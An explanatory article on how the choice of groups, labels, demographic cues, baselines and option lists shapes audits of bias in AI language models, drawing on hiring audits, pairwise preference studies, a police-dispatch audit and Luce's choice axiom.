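# How the choice of comparison set shapes audits of AI models' group preferences

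## What an audit of group preferences measures

An audit of group preferences tests whether an AI model, usually a large language model, favours some groups of people over others in what it chooses, rates or says. The groups may differ by nationality, race, sex, religion or politics. The auditor asks the model many questions in which only the group changes, and measures how the answers differ.

An audit of group preferences measures bias by comparison. If a model recommends 46% of the applicants who have one kind of name, that figure alone cannot show whether the model is biased. The comparison set is everything the auditor measures a group's result against. It consists of the other groups, the labels for them, the other options in the question, and the baseline, which is the group or standard from which a difference counts as bias. Auditors choose all of this before they collect any data,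 and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Matched applications

In a correspondence audit, a method from labour economics, the auditor sends out applications that are identical except for a name or some other cue to the applicant's group, and compares the replies. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They took distinctively White and African-American first names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped the names that failed this check, such as Maurice and Jerome.

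Applicants with White names needed to send about 10 résumés for each callback, and applicants with African-American names about 15. The names were assigned to résumés at random, so they must account for the gap. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but critics doubted that training could make two people alike in everything but race. Fictitious résumés avoid this problem and are inexpensive to send. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports on a later study that sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

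The design hardly changes when a language model replaces the employer. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to one candidate at a time. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. A gap can come only from pairs in which the two candidates got different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, answering "yes" to only the White-named candidate in 953 and to only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The 13 newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

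Auditors can vary more than the name on a résumé and collect more than a yes-or-no answer. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name and honorific, pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and some descriptive wording. Five models then estimated a salary, listed suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, but the job lists tilted only slightly towards managerial posts for men, so an audit of the job lists alone would have found little difference between genders.

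Strictly, all these results concern cues, not groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan noted this about their own study, in which they varied how Black or White a name sounds.

### Pairwise questions and fitted scores

In a pairwise preference audit, which involves no applicants, the auditor writes a list of outcomes, shows them to the model two at a time and asks which it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. For each question, they labelled two of them "Option A" and "Option B", asked the model which one it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. This is a forced choice, meaning the model must pick one option and cannot answer with a tie. They asked each question with the options in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on which comes first. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses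 the same question word for word.

A list of 500 outcomes makes 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues used an algorithm to select the pairs most worth asking about. With a shorter list, an auditor can ask about every pair. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this, and one of its lists has 50 jokes, which make 1,225 pairs.

The auditor then uses odds to turn thousands of letters into one number per outcome. Suppose a model picks X over Y in 70 of 100 trials. The odds of X against Y are X's probability divided by Y's, here 70% divided by 30%, or 2.33. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 0.85. An even split has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The odds of Y against X are 0.43, and the log-odds are −0.85. Unlike plain odds, log-odds therefore put equally strong but opposite preferences at equal distances from zero. The same calculation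 works when a question offers more than two options, so shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give odds of 1.67 between the first option and the second.

To fit scores to choices, a computer gives each item a score, uses the scores to predict how often the AI model will pick each item over each other item, and adjusts the scores until the predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common version of this method, the gap between two scores is the log-odds of picking one item over the other. If the AI model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time, X scores 0.85 above Y, and Y scores 0.85 above Z. The gap between X and Z is then 1.69, which predicts that the AI model will pick X over Z 84% of the time, even if that pair was never tested. Mazeika and colleagues fit a similar model that gives each outcome a spread as well as a score.

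Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero and the auditor has to pick one.

A single score per item also assumes that the model's preferences form a single ordering. If a model picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each 70% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same score and wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. Such cycles are rare in large models. Mazeika and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled from the largest. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports that several orderings predict a model's preferences better than one, so a group's fitted score is better read as a summary than as a quantity stored in the model.

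A correspondence audit gives the model a task that an employer might really give it, but covers a handful of groups. A pairwise audit can place hundreds of outcomes on one scale and use it to compute exchange rates, meaning how many people of one group have the same total value as one person of another under the model's fitted scores. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rate was about ten Americans to one Japanese person. However, the answers are stated preferences about imaginary states of the world, and the audit doesn't measure how far they carry over to the model's behavior in a real task.

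### The choices, in order

Both designs oblige the auditor to settle the same matters, in roughly this order.

1. Which groups to compare. Gao and colleagues compared two racial groups, Keita and colleagues six. A group that the auditor leaves out cannot turn up as favoured or disfavoured.
2. How to signal each group: by a name, a dialect, a club membership or a plain statement. Tonneau and colleagues, whose results *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises, tried different cues for the same groups over 14.8 million prompts. The size of the measured bias changed with the cue, and so did its direction.
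3. What the model sees together. The auditor can put each case in its own prompt (one-at-a-time) or several cases in one prompt (side-by-side). Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, did both with requests for financial aid, showing them to 14 models singly and in sets of two, four or five.
4. Which answers to accept. The model may give a "yes", a rating, a ranking or a sum of money, and it may or may not have the right to call a tie. When *Beyond the Name* (2026) allowed ties between résumés, seven of nine models returned them for at least 94% of pairs.
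5. Which items go into the analysis as a whole, since averages and fitted scores draw on all of them at once.
6. Which group or standard to use as the baseline.

### Option list and item pool

An auditor can add an alternative to the option list or to the item pool, and the effects differ. The option list is the set of alternatives that a model sees together in one prompt. The item pool is all the alternatives that the auditor compares over the audit. In the main experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, the item pool has 500 entries and every option list has two.

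Suppose the auditor adds a 501st outcome to that pool. The prompt comparing outcome 1 with outcome 2 stays the same, so the model's answer to it has no reason to change. The averages and fitted scores may well change, but only through the auditor's calculations. If the auditor instead adds a third option to the prompt itself, the model's preference between the first two may shift. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, observed such shifts in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They concluded that its probabilities are best read as relative to that list. Adding a group can therefore change an audit's result by changing the model's answers or only the calculations, and readers need to know whether the group was added to the prompt or to the pool.

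### A toy example with three groups

A model picks group A over group B 50% of the time, and picks either one over group C 70% of the time. The auditor always asks about two groups at a time, and these percentages stay fixed throughout. Scores of 0 for A, 0 for B and −0.85 for C reproduce all three percentages.

| Groups in the item pool | Baseline | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Verdict |
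|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | 0 | 0 | none | No bias |
| A, B, C | A | 0 | 0 | −0.85 | C disfavoured |
| A, B, C | C | +0.85 | +0.85 | 0 | A and B favoured |
| A, B, C | Average of the three | +0.28 | +0.28 | −0.56 | A and B mildly favoured, C disfavoured |

All four auditors describe the model correctly, but the one who compared only A and B doesn't know that C loses to both. The other three have the same facts, and each could convert their scores into a colleague's by adding a constant. Their verdicts would still lead people to act differently, because "C disfavoured" suggests a harm to repair, while "A and B favoured" suggests a privilege to remove. The model's answers don't determine which description is right.

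The average is the least stable of these baselines because it depends on which groups are in the pool. If the auditor adds a group D that the model treats exactly as it treats C, the score of C rises from −0.56 to −0.42 and the scores of A and B rise from +0.28 to +0.42, although no answer about A, B or C has changed. Plain win rates also depend on the pool. A wins 50% of its comparisons when B is the only rival and 60% on average once C is added.

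In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model play 20 invented people from each group and choose between two everyday actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. They measured disparity as the highest group's rate of choosing a given action minus the lowest group's. If the existing groups' rates stay the same, adding another group can widen this gap but cannot narrow it. They compared six racial groups and three gender identities, so the raw gaps for race had more chances to be large. The raw gap does not account for the number of groups, but their significance test does, because it simulates results in which all the groups share one rate.

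### Who uses the results

Regulators already require audits of this general kind. New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool without a bias audit, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The city's rule, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, requires auditors to divide each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category, so the baseline is fixed in law. Courts may also need such evidence. Gao and colleagues cite a June 2026 ruling that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action discrimination claims. The US government is the largest buyer, and OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office,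 gave federal agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies so that contracts for language models require compliance with those principles. Vendors must measure and disclose political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Developers also respond to bad publicity. Alexander and colleagues note that makers of face-analysis software improved their products after a public audit named them. Journalists supply much of that publicity, and a ratio of ten American lives to one Japanese life is easy to report in a headline.

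All these users need to know whether a verdict reflects the model or the audit. Lukk lists earlier hiring audits that reached opposite conclusions about the same models, and Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that how an audit was constructed mattered more than the applicants' demographics. A regulator could therefore clear a product that a buyer rejects, even if both have sound data. Hickok (2026) objects that the federal memorandum lets vendors evaluate their own models. Self-testing makes the problem worse because a vendor who compares only A with B can truthfully report no bias, and the buyer will not hear about C unless the vendor has to publish the comparison set.

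## Choosing the groups and their names

Every audit of group preferences starts from a list of groups. The auditor decides which kinds of group to include, how finely to divide them and what to call them. A longer or finer list lets the auditor find more, but it requires more prompts and produces more chance differences. The choice of name can also change the result. In one audit from 2025, two names for much the same people received scores near opposite ends of the scale.

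### Which groups to cover

The simplest argument for a long list of categories is that auditors find new gaps when they add new categories. Mazeika and colleagues had published exchange rates between countries. Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, reran their experiment that October on newer models and added race, sex and immigration status. Arctotherium expressed concern that military analysts might use a model to draw up plans without knowing its preferences.

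In GPT-5's scores, one person from any non-white group equaled about 20 white people. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 showed nearly the same pattern. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one Black person equaled 8 white people and one South Asian person equaled 18. The gaps by sex were smaller. Three men equaled two women for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 4.35 men equaled one woman for GPT-5 Mini. On immigration, the direction of the gap varied by model. GPT-5 counted most kinds of immigrant as worth two to three native-born Americans, while DeepSeek V3.1 counted one native-born American as worth 4.33 skilled immigrants. Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast gave people of different races and sexes about equal weight.

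Follow-ups added more categories. When Arctotherium compared political affiliations, most models valued environmentalists and socialists above capitalists. Most also saved queer and trans people before straight and cisgender people. By December 2025, Arctotherium had added Israelis and Palestinians.

Arctotherium sorted the models in the October post into four "moral universes" and thought that only Grok's was deliberate, because it came close to Musk's views. But Grok's equal treatment of groups could have other causes, so the result alone doesn't show intent. Arctotherium also asked developers to decide what their models should value and to publish the decision, a request that doesn't depend on whether Grok's values were deliberate.

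Arctotherium's immigration list included native-born Americans, several kinds of immigrant and, oddly, agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. ICE agents came last in GPT-5's scores, with 33 agents equal to one legal immigrant. In Claude Haiku 4.5's scores, about 7,000 agents equalled one undocumented immigrant, the most striking ratio in the post.

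"ICE agent" is a job, while every other entry on the list is an immigration status. The categories also overlap, since an agent can be a native-born American. With no other occupation on the list, nobody can tell whether the models disfavour ICE agents in particular, police officers in general, or anyone who appears as the opponent of the other groups. The outlet Pirate Wires, introducing Arctotherium's November post, wrote that most models also valued other law enforcers less, which would make this a finding more about policing than immigration. It is reasonable to ask about ICE agents, but they belong on a list of occupations, with police officers, soldiers, nurses and tax inspectors.

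No list can cover everyone, so much depends on whether results for a few categories predict the rest. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested a similar assumption about cultural values. They used a standard survey that scores countries on six dimensions devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism against collectivism. Five models answered the survey as if they came from particular countries, 65 in all. The researchers then grouped countries with similar values into clusters, first using all six dimensions, then using every smaller combination of them. If a few dimensions were enough, the clusters would be much the same.

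Clusters based on only a few dimensions matched those from the full set little better than random grouping would, both for human survey answers and for the models. With most of the dimensions included, agreement rose above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical clusters. This high agreement is less informative than the poor match, because a selection of five dimensions contains five-sixths of the full set's data. The dimension that did most to reproduce the full clusters was indulgence versus restraint in the human data and uncertainty avoidance in the models' data, so an auditor could not have relied on knowledge of people to choose which dimensions to keep for a model.

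The test has two weaknesses. First, each model answered for only 13 countries, so some of the differences between countries may be differences between models. Second, Khan and colleagues studied dimensions of value, whereas a group-preference audit studies which groups a model favours, so their result applies to such audits only by analogy. The result still puts the burden of proof on an auditor who tests race and then makes a claim about "demographic bias" in general.

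The argument for a short list of groups is mostly statistical. With 5 groups there are 10 pairs to compare, and with 20 there are 190. At the usual 5% threshold, a model with no preferences would show about 9 or 10 "significant" gaps among those 190 pairs. Corrections for multiple comparisons remove most of these false alarms, but they also make the audit more likely to miss small real effects. A short list with a reason for each group is better than a long list the auditor can't test properly.

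### One group, two labels

Arctotherium's immigration list contained both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", labels that describe largely the same people. In Claude Haiku 4.5's scores, undocumented immigrants were the most valued category, worth more than three times as much as immigrants of no stated kind, four times as much as legal immigrants and over 40 times as much as native-born Americans. Illegal aliens were second from the bottom, above only ICE agents.

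The published figures put the gap between "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" at roughly 40- to 70-fold. Haiku valued an undocumented immigrant more than 40 times as much as a native-born American and ranked illegal aliens below native-born Americans, which gives the lower bound. It also valued an undocumented immigrant as much as about 7,000 ICE agents and preferred saving one illegal alien to saving 100 agents, which gives the upper bound. The choice of label therefore determines whether Haiku appears to value people who are in the United States unlawfully above or below native-born Americans.

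Similarly, GPT-5 valued all the immigrant categories about equally except illegal aliens, who were worth roughly an eleventh as much as legal immigrants by Arctotherium's ratios.

Commenters took this as a sign that the models respond to the tone of a label. In *How do LLM's trade off lives between different categories?*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one of them pointed out that different people use "illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant." "Illegal alien" has largely disappeared from elite writing, so most of its remaining uses are probably in places hostile to immigration. "Undocumented immigrant" is newer, and the people who use it mainly support immigration. A model that learned from such text would associate the first phrase with hostility and the second with sympathy, regardless of what it had learned about the people themselves.

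This explanation fits the immigration results well. It is harder to apply to race, where "white" and "Black" are parallel labels in ordinary use. Another commenter applied it to race anyway and made testable predictions. If tone drives the scores, "mother" and "father" should score closer together than "women" and "men", people with brown and blue eyes should score about equally, and "American with German ancestry" should score well above "white". The third prediction is the most useful, because most Americans with German ancestry are white. If that phrase also scored low, tone would be a poor explanation.

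A tone effect could still do harm, because people who use a model write in their own vocabulary. A caseworker who types "illegal alien" may get a different answer from one who types "undocumented immigrant". To remove a tone effect, a developer would have to make the model treat synonyms alike, whereas removing a preference between groups would require changing how the model treats people.

Auditors can choose among several kinds of label. A legal or census term is precise and easy to defend, but ordinary users seldom write it. The name that members of a group use for themselves avoids insulting them, but it may also carry the positive tone of the texts in which it usually appears. The everyday term is realistic, but contested groups may have two, associated with opposing political views. Since no label is neutral in every respect, it makes sense for auditors to use more than one and report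 how much the results vary between them.

The choice of label can change which group a model appears to prefer. For example, an auditor might fit scores to a model's choices using two labels for each of two groups. Group A scores 0.9 under its first label and 0.1 under its second, while group B scores 0.4 and 0.2. An auditor who used only one label per group could have reported that A leads by 0.7 or 0.5, or that B leads by 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the labels. On average A leads by 0.2, but A's two labels differ by 0.8, so the results show a large label effect and no dependable preference between the groups.

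Some lists already include the names needed for this check. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) lists "rich people", "wealthy people" and "upper-class people", as well as both "non-binary people" and "nonbinary people". The last two names refer to the same people, so any consistent difference between their scores shows how much spelling alone can change a result. The list also repeats the problem of the ICE agents by placing refugees, US citizens and formerly incarcerated people under socioeconomic status.

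### How finely to divide

An auditor who compares men with women and, separately, Black people with White people can miss a preference that appears only when race and sex are combined. Suppose a model screens 1,000 job applicants, 250 from each combination of race and sex, and recommends the following share of each group.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 60% | 50% |
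| Black | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Black women and White men each have a 20-percentage-point lower chance of a recommendation than Black men and White women. Comparing by race alone or by sex alone shows no gap, because the differences are equal in size and opposite in direction and cancel out in the averages.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, by analogy with drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their more extreme example, a classifier accepts all the Black men and White women and nobody else, so it accepts half of each race and half of each sex. They noted that this pattern can arise by accident as well as by design.

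Their formal definition has two ingredients for each group *g*. The first, α(*g*), is the group's share of the population. The second, β(*g*), is the distance between the group's acceptance rate and the overall acceptance rate. A classifier is fair to within a tolerance γ if

α(*g*) × β(*g*) ≤ γ

for every group *g* in a collection that the auditor has specified. In the table above, Black women are a quarter of the applicants and their rate is 10 points below the overall 50%, so the product is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. With a tolerance of 0.02 the model fails. Had the collection contained only the two races and the two sexes, every product would have been zero and the model would have passed at any tolerance. In Kearns and colleagues' extreme example the product is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125.

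The formula multiplies by group size because small groups are hard to measure, but this can hide large gaps for minorities. A group that makes up 2% of the population and has an acceptance rate 50 points below the average scores only 0.01, which passes at the tolerance that the Black women in the table failed. The formula also assumes a real population, but in a matched audit the auditor writes the applications and decides how many each group gets, so α reflects the auditor's choices. It is better to report β for each group with its margin of error. If the audit needs a single weighted total, the shares should come from outside the audit, for instance from the employer's actual applicants.

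An auditor cannot demand fairness for every conceivable subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues pointed out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong. The auditor has to choose the groups by a rule that does not depend on the results, such as "all combinations of race, sex and religion". Even then, the number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 full combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group in such a collection can be computationally intractable, even for simple kinds of group. In practice, ordinary machine-learning methods often work, and Kearns and colleagues used one to search groups defined over 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime.

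The problem also occurs in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfied the test for each attribute alone but left substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

Sample size limits how finely auditors can divide people into groups. If an auditor splits 1,200 separate prompts between two groups, and the model says "yes" about half the time, the standard error of the gap between the groups is about 2.9 percentage points. If the auditor splits the same prompts among twelve groups, such as the combinations of six racial groups and two genders in Keita and colleagues' résumé audit, each group gets 100 prompts, and the standard error of the gap between any two is about 7.1 points. A real difference of 5 points would then be hard to distinguish from noise.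 Asking about the same résumé under each identity, as Keita and colleagues did, reduces the noise, but the auditor's budget still limits the number of groups.

### Opposite effects in police dispatch

Differences between groups can cancel out across situations and languages, just as they can across subgroups. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked for a priority level from 1 (no officer needs to respond) to 5 (exceptional immediate danger). They wrote 15 pairs of transcripts, five each for religious appearance, gender and race, and ran every transcript 30 times per model in each of English and Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 answers. The two transcripts in a pair differed in one cue. For religion, one version added Islamic dress or a Muslim name. For race,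 one version called the suspect a Black man and the other gave no race. For gender, one version had a woman and the other a man.

Language made a difference within the separate categories, but this difference is not visible in the overall averages. Ignoring direction, the cue moved the priority by an average of 0.133 levels in English and 0.128 in Mandarin.

| Category | Average shift in English | Average shift in Mandarin |
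|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 |

Gender effects were about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and race effects were about twice as large in English as in Mandarin. These differences nearly cancel in the total, but an audit in only one language would have understated either the gender or the race effect by about half.

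The direction of the effect also varied. When a man left a backpack in a subway station and walked off, the Muslim cue raised the priority by 0.385 levels in English. When a man with a backpack stood around near a monument, the same kind of cue lowered it by 0.233. The signed effects average to an increase of only 0.076, although both scenarios showed a clear shift. Guey and colleagues avoided this cancellation in their main comparisons by averaging absolute values. However, absolute values are never negative, so random variation alone pushes their average above zero, and the average doesn't show whom the model favours. Auditors should therefore report both the signed and absolute averages.

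The choice of scenario mattered more than the choice of group. The average shift was 0.015 levels in six scenarios, all violent incidents in progress, and 0.207 in the other nine, where the call didn't make the right priority clear. An auditor who tested only clear-cut emergencies would have concluded that the eleven models were nearly unbiased.

In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average shift of 0.077 for race, slightly below the average of 0.082 for all the models. A buyer who had tested only race would have had no warning of its shift for religion, which was 0.433 against an average of 0.193.

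The ranking of the categories is less reliable. The gender pairs compare two stated groups, while the religion and race pairs compare a stated group with no stated group. No caller described the suspect as a White man, so the race result may partly reflect the effect of mentioning race at all. Guey and colleagues warn against reading the order as a ranking of prejudices, and suggest that a turban or a hijab may be a clearer signal than the words "Black man".

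### Names and other indirect cues

An auditor can state a person's group or let the model infer it from a name. An explicit label leaves no doubt about the group and changes little else in the prompt, but it makes the test easy to recognise, and few real applicants state their race. Names are more natural, and they connect an audit to decades of research on employers. But a name can suggest more than race. Vohra and Ravikiran, who used only names, acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from the social class a name suggests, and that people also rate names by how foreign they sound. If a model marks down an applicant with an unfamiliar surname, the cause may be ethnicity, presumed immigration or presumed poverty.

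The most thorough comparison of cues is *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026). It tested three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. The right answers to these requests do not depend on race or gender. The prompts signalled the user's group by giving a first name, stating the group, including earlier conversations by a real person from that group, or, for race only, putting the request into African American Vernacular English.

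How a group was signalled affected the answers more than which group it was. For each prompt, the researchers measured how far a cue shifted the answer from the no-cue answer, then correlated these shifts. The correlation was about 0.98 between Black and White users signalled by the same kind of cue, but about 0.66 for one group signalled by different kinds of cue. Different name lists produced almost identical shifts, even though few names appeared on more than one list, so swapping one list for another barely tests the result.

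Three models and three tasks gave nine combinations in which to compare Black and White users. In eight of them, at least two cues produced gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of eight of the nine combinations for gender. An auditor who used a single cue would have found a gap in a different direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

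This is partly because models often fail to infer the user's race from a name. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from a name, depending on the list. Llama 3.1, an older open model from Meta, identified them from names 4.7% to 11.2% of the time. An audit that finds no group differences is therefore hard to interpret. None of the 36 comparisons that Vohra and Ravikiran had planned survived statistical correction, but their models may have been fair or may not have registered the groups. They note that weak perception of the names could have shrunk the differences.

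The third model, OLMo 2, however, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than any other model's. The dialect versions also had a lower reading level than the originals, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. A model can give speakers of a dialect different advice because of the form of their sentences, even if it doesn't classify them by race.

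The same doubt applies to direct comparisons of labels and names. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), which tests moral choices between people, found that most models showed less net bias when cultural names replaced explicit descriptions. The models may treat named individuals more evenly, or they may not recognise the group from the name. Some of the drop could also come from opposite effects cancelling out, because the measure subtracts decisions against a group from decisions in its favour and averages over groups.

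Models also infer class from indirect cues to race. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when given such cues and asked for the person's socioeconomic status, answered "lower-class" 12% of the time for Black people, 4% for White people and never for other racial groups. It answered "upper-class" most often when the prompt contained an Asian name. A gap in results between names may therefore partly reflect the class that the model infers from them.

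An auditor can separate class from another attribute that a name signals by varying both. The Chilean case study in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) varies gender and class, using first names and surnames that earlier research had linked to high or low status in Chile. The combinations give four kinds of user: high-status women, high-status men, low-status women and low-status men. The gap between women and men of the same status is a gender effect, and the gap between high-status and low-status women is a class effect.

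Such names do not exist everywhere. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) argues that names carry no consistent signal of class or age, and that what they signal changes with language, culture and time. The Chilean names suggest that this claim is too broad for class, at least within one country, but an auditor cannot assume that a name list from one country will work in another. *ImplicitBBQ* instead uses characteristics associated with a group, which can also signal age and class. These make the problem of mixed signals worse in one respect, because a habit or possession may itself be relevant to the decision.

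### Drawing up a list and defending it

The following procedure applies these findings. Its example is a city that wants to know whether a chatbot treats immigrants fairly when it sorts requests for housing repairs.

1. **Start from the decision and the people it affects.** The city's tenancy records and the law on housing discrimination are better sources for the list than an earlier paper's appendix. Which groups count as a majority or a minority depends on the place, so an audit in several languages may need several lists. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in stories that models write, registered separate majority and protected groups for each prompt language before testing.

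2. **Put one kind of group on each list.** Native-born citizens, legal immigrants and undocumented immigrants all answer the question "what is this person's immigration status?" Housing inspectors and ICE agents do not. If the city cares about them, they go on a list of occupations, with other occupations for comparison.

3. **Decide which combinations to test, and count the prompts.** Three statuses and two sexes make six groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap between two of them, with answers split about evenly and a 5% significance threshold, the city needs about 1,570 separate prompts per group, or 9,420 in all. If it cannot afford that, it should drop a division and state that it did not test for it.

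4. **Give every group at least two labels.** One should be the official term and another a term that tenants or staff really use. If a group's own labels differ from each other by as much as the groups do, the audit has not established a preference between the groups. Testing three labels per group at full precision triples the bill to 28,260 prompts, so the city may prefer to run the extra labels on a smaller sample and accept a wider margin of error.

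5. **Add an indirect cue, and check that the model notices it.** Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in Chicago what race a name suggested. The equivalent here is to ask the chatbot, in a separate prompt, what it infers about the tenant. Results should appear cue by cue, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, because a pooled figure would hide the disagreements.

6. **Look for cues that are already in the text.** The repair requests must not reveal a tenant's background before the auditor adds a label. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work in which nine open models could pick up demographic identity from the prose of résumés, even after the removal of identifying details.

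7. **Write down a reason for each inclusion and each obvious omission.** "We left out asylum seekers because the city houses them under a separate programme" is a reason that a critic can check. So is "we could not afford a seventh group". The report should then confine its verdict to the groups, labels and languages on the list. If the city tested immigration status in English, it can say nothing yet about religion, or about tenants who write in Spanish.

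## Why other options can change a choice between two

Once auditors have a list of groups, they must decide how many to show the model at once. Asking about five groups together is faster than asking about them in pairs, but it measures the same preferences only if the model's choice between any two groups doesn't depend on the others on the list. Economists and psychologists have studied this condition in people since the 1950s and have found that it fails in several predictable ways.

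### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for how choices depend on the list. Each option has a fixed positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the summed strengths of everything on the list. With *v* for strength and *S* for the option list, Rajput and colleagues write the rule as

P(*A* | *S*) = *v*(*A*) / Σ *v*(*j*), summing over every option *j* in *S*.

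In the odds of A against B, both probabilities have the same sum underneath, so it cancels:

P(*A* | *S*) / P(*B* | *S*) = *v*(*A*) / *v*(*B*).

No other option appears on the right-hand side, so adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. Choice theorists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. A new option can be "irrelevant" in this sense even if it takes most of the choices, provided it takes the same proportion from each of the others.

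The model in the earlier toy example split evenly between groups A and B and picked each of them over group C 70% of the time. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0.43 for A, B and C reproduce those figures. If the model sees all three groups in one prompt, Luce's rule predicts shares of 41%, 41% and 18%. A's share falls from 50% to 41%, but A and B are still equal, and the odds of A against C are still 2.33 to 1.

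The Bradley–Terry model, which auditors fit to pairwise answers, is Luce's rule for lists of two, and its scores are the logarithms of the strengths. An auditor who uses those scores to predict choices from a longer list assumes that the rule holds there too, which consistent pairwise answers don't establish. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a review of experiments on people, note that independence implies weak stochastic transitivity: if someone picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, they also pick X over Z at least half the time. Mazeika and colleagues found very few cycles in the preferences of large models, but transitivity doesn't imply independence, so a model without cycles can still violate independence when it sees three options together.

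### Buses and duplicate groups

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's rule in 1960, and his objection became famous as the red-bus, blue-bus problem, which Blavatskyy (2023) restates. Suppose a traveller takes the car half the time and a blue bus half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its paint. The three options have equal strengths, so Luce's rule gives each of them a third. But the new bus gives the traveller no reason to use the car less, so intuitively the car should keep its 50% and the two buses should get 25% each. Independence then fails, because the odds of the car against the blue bus double from 1 to 2.

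The same thing can happen when an auditor divides a group. Suppose an auditor asks whether refugees or veterans should come first for emergency housing, and the model picks refugees 60% of the time and veterans 40%. The auditor then replaces "refugees" with Syrian, Sudanese and Ukrainian refugees. The table gives the shares in two cases. In the first, the model follows Luce's rule and each new group is as strong as the old one. In the second, the model treats the three new groups as near-duplicates, like the buses.

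| Option | Undivided list | Divided list, Luce's rule | Divided list, near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 40% | 18% | 40% |
| Each refugee group | none | 27% | 20% |
| All refugees | 60% | 82% | 60% |

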